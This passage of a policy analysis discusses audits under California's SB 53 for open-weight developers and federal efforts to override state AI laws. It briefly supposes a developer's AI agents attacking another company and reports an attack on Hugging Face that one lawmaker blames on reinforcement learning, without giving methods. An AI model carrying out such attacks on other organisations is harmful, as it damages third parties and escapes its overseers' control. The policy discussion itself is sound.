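An audit suits open developers if it checks whether a company did what it said it did, because the developer controls the test records, security and release decision that the auditor can examine. An audit suits them badly if the auditor has to certify that a model is safe, because other people can change the model once it is published. Both kinds can be called an "audit", so a group that supports one may not support the other.

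Cost matters less if only large developers pay. But if an auditor found that a company had underestimated what people could do with a modified model, the auditor might advise it to keep the weights private. That would also affect community labs, even though they are never audited.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Strengthening SB 53 will achieve nothing if Congress overrides it. When the governor's working group published its report in 2025, President Trump's spending package included a moratorium on state AI rules. Government Technology quotes the group's argument that carefully written state policies can protect consumers and still leave room for federal action. Congress dropped the moratorium, but Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes a three-year override.

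The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a federal statute can cancel state laws on the day it takes effect, while a federal office may need years to hire staff and develop tests. In the meantime, a developer whose agents attacked another company might have no AI-specific duty to report the attack.

Wiener has tried to use the argument for federal rules in SB 53's favor. In February 2026 he said the law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who preferred federal rules, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the attack.

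A group's opposition to an override is a poor sign that it will defend disclosure rules. A broad override would also remove state laws on privacy, chatbots and children's safety, so a digital-rights group could fight it to protect those laws and have no opinion about SB 53. The whistleblower groups that opposed an override in December 2025, for example, were mainly defending protections for employees. CDT's criticism of the White House framework the following March was about its internal contradictions.

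Support for an override is just as ambiguous. An open-source developer might back a federal bill that copied most of SB 53 because it prefers one national disclosure law to three state laws with different deadlines. A bill that cancelled only SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and left state privacy and consumer laws alone, would be a clearer test, because any group that opposed it would be defending disclosure and audits for their own sake.
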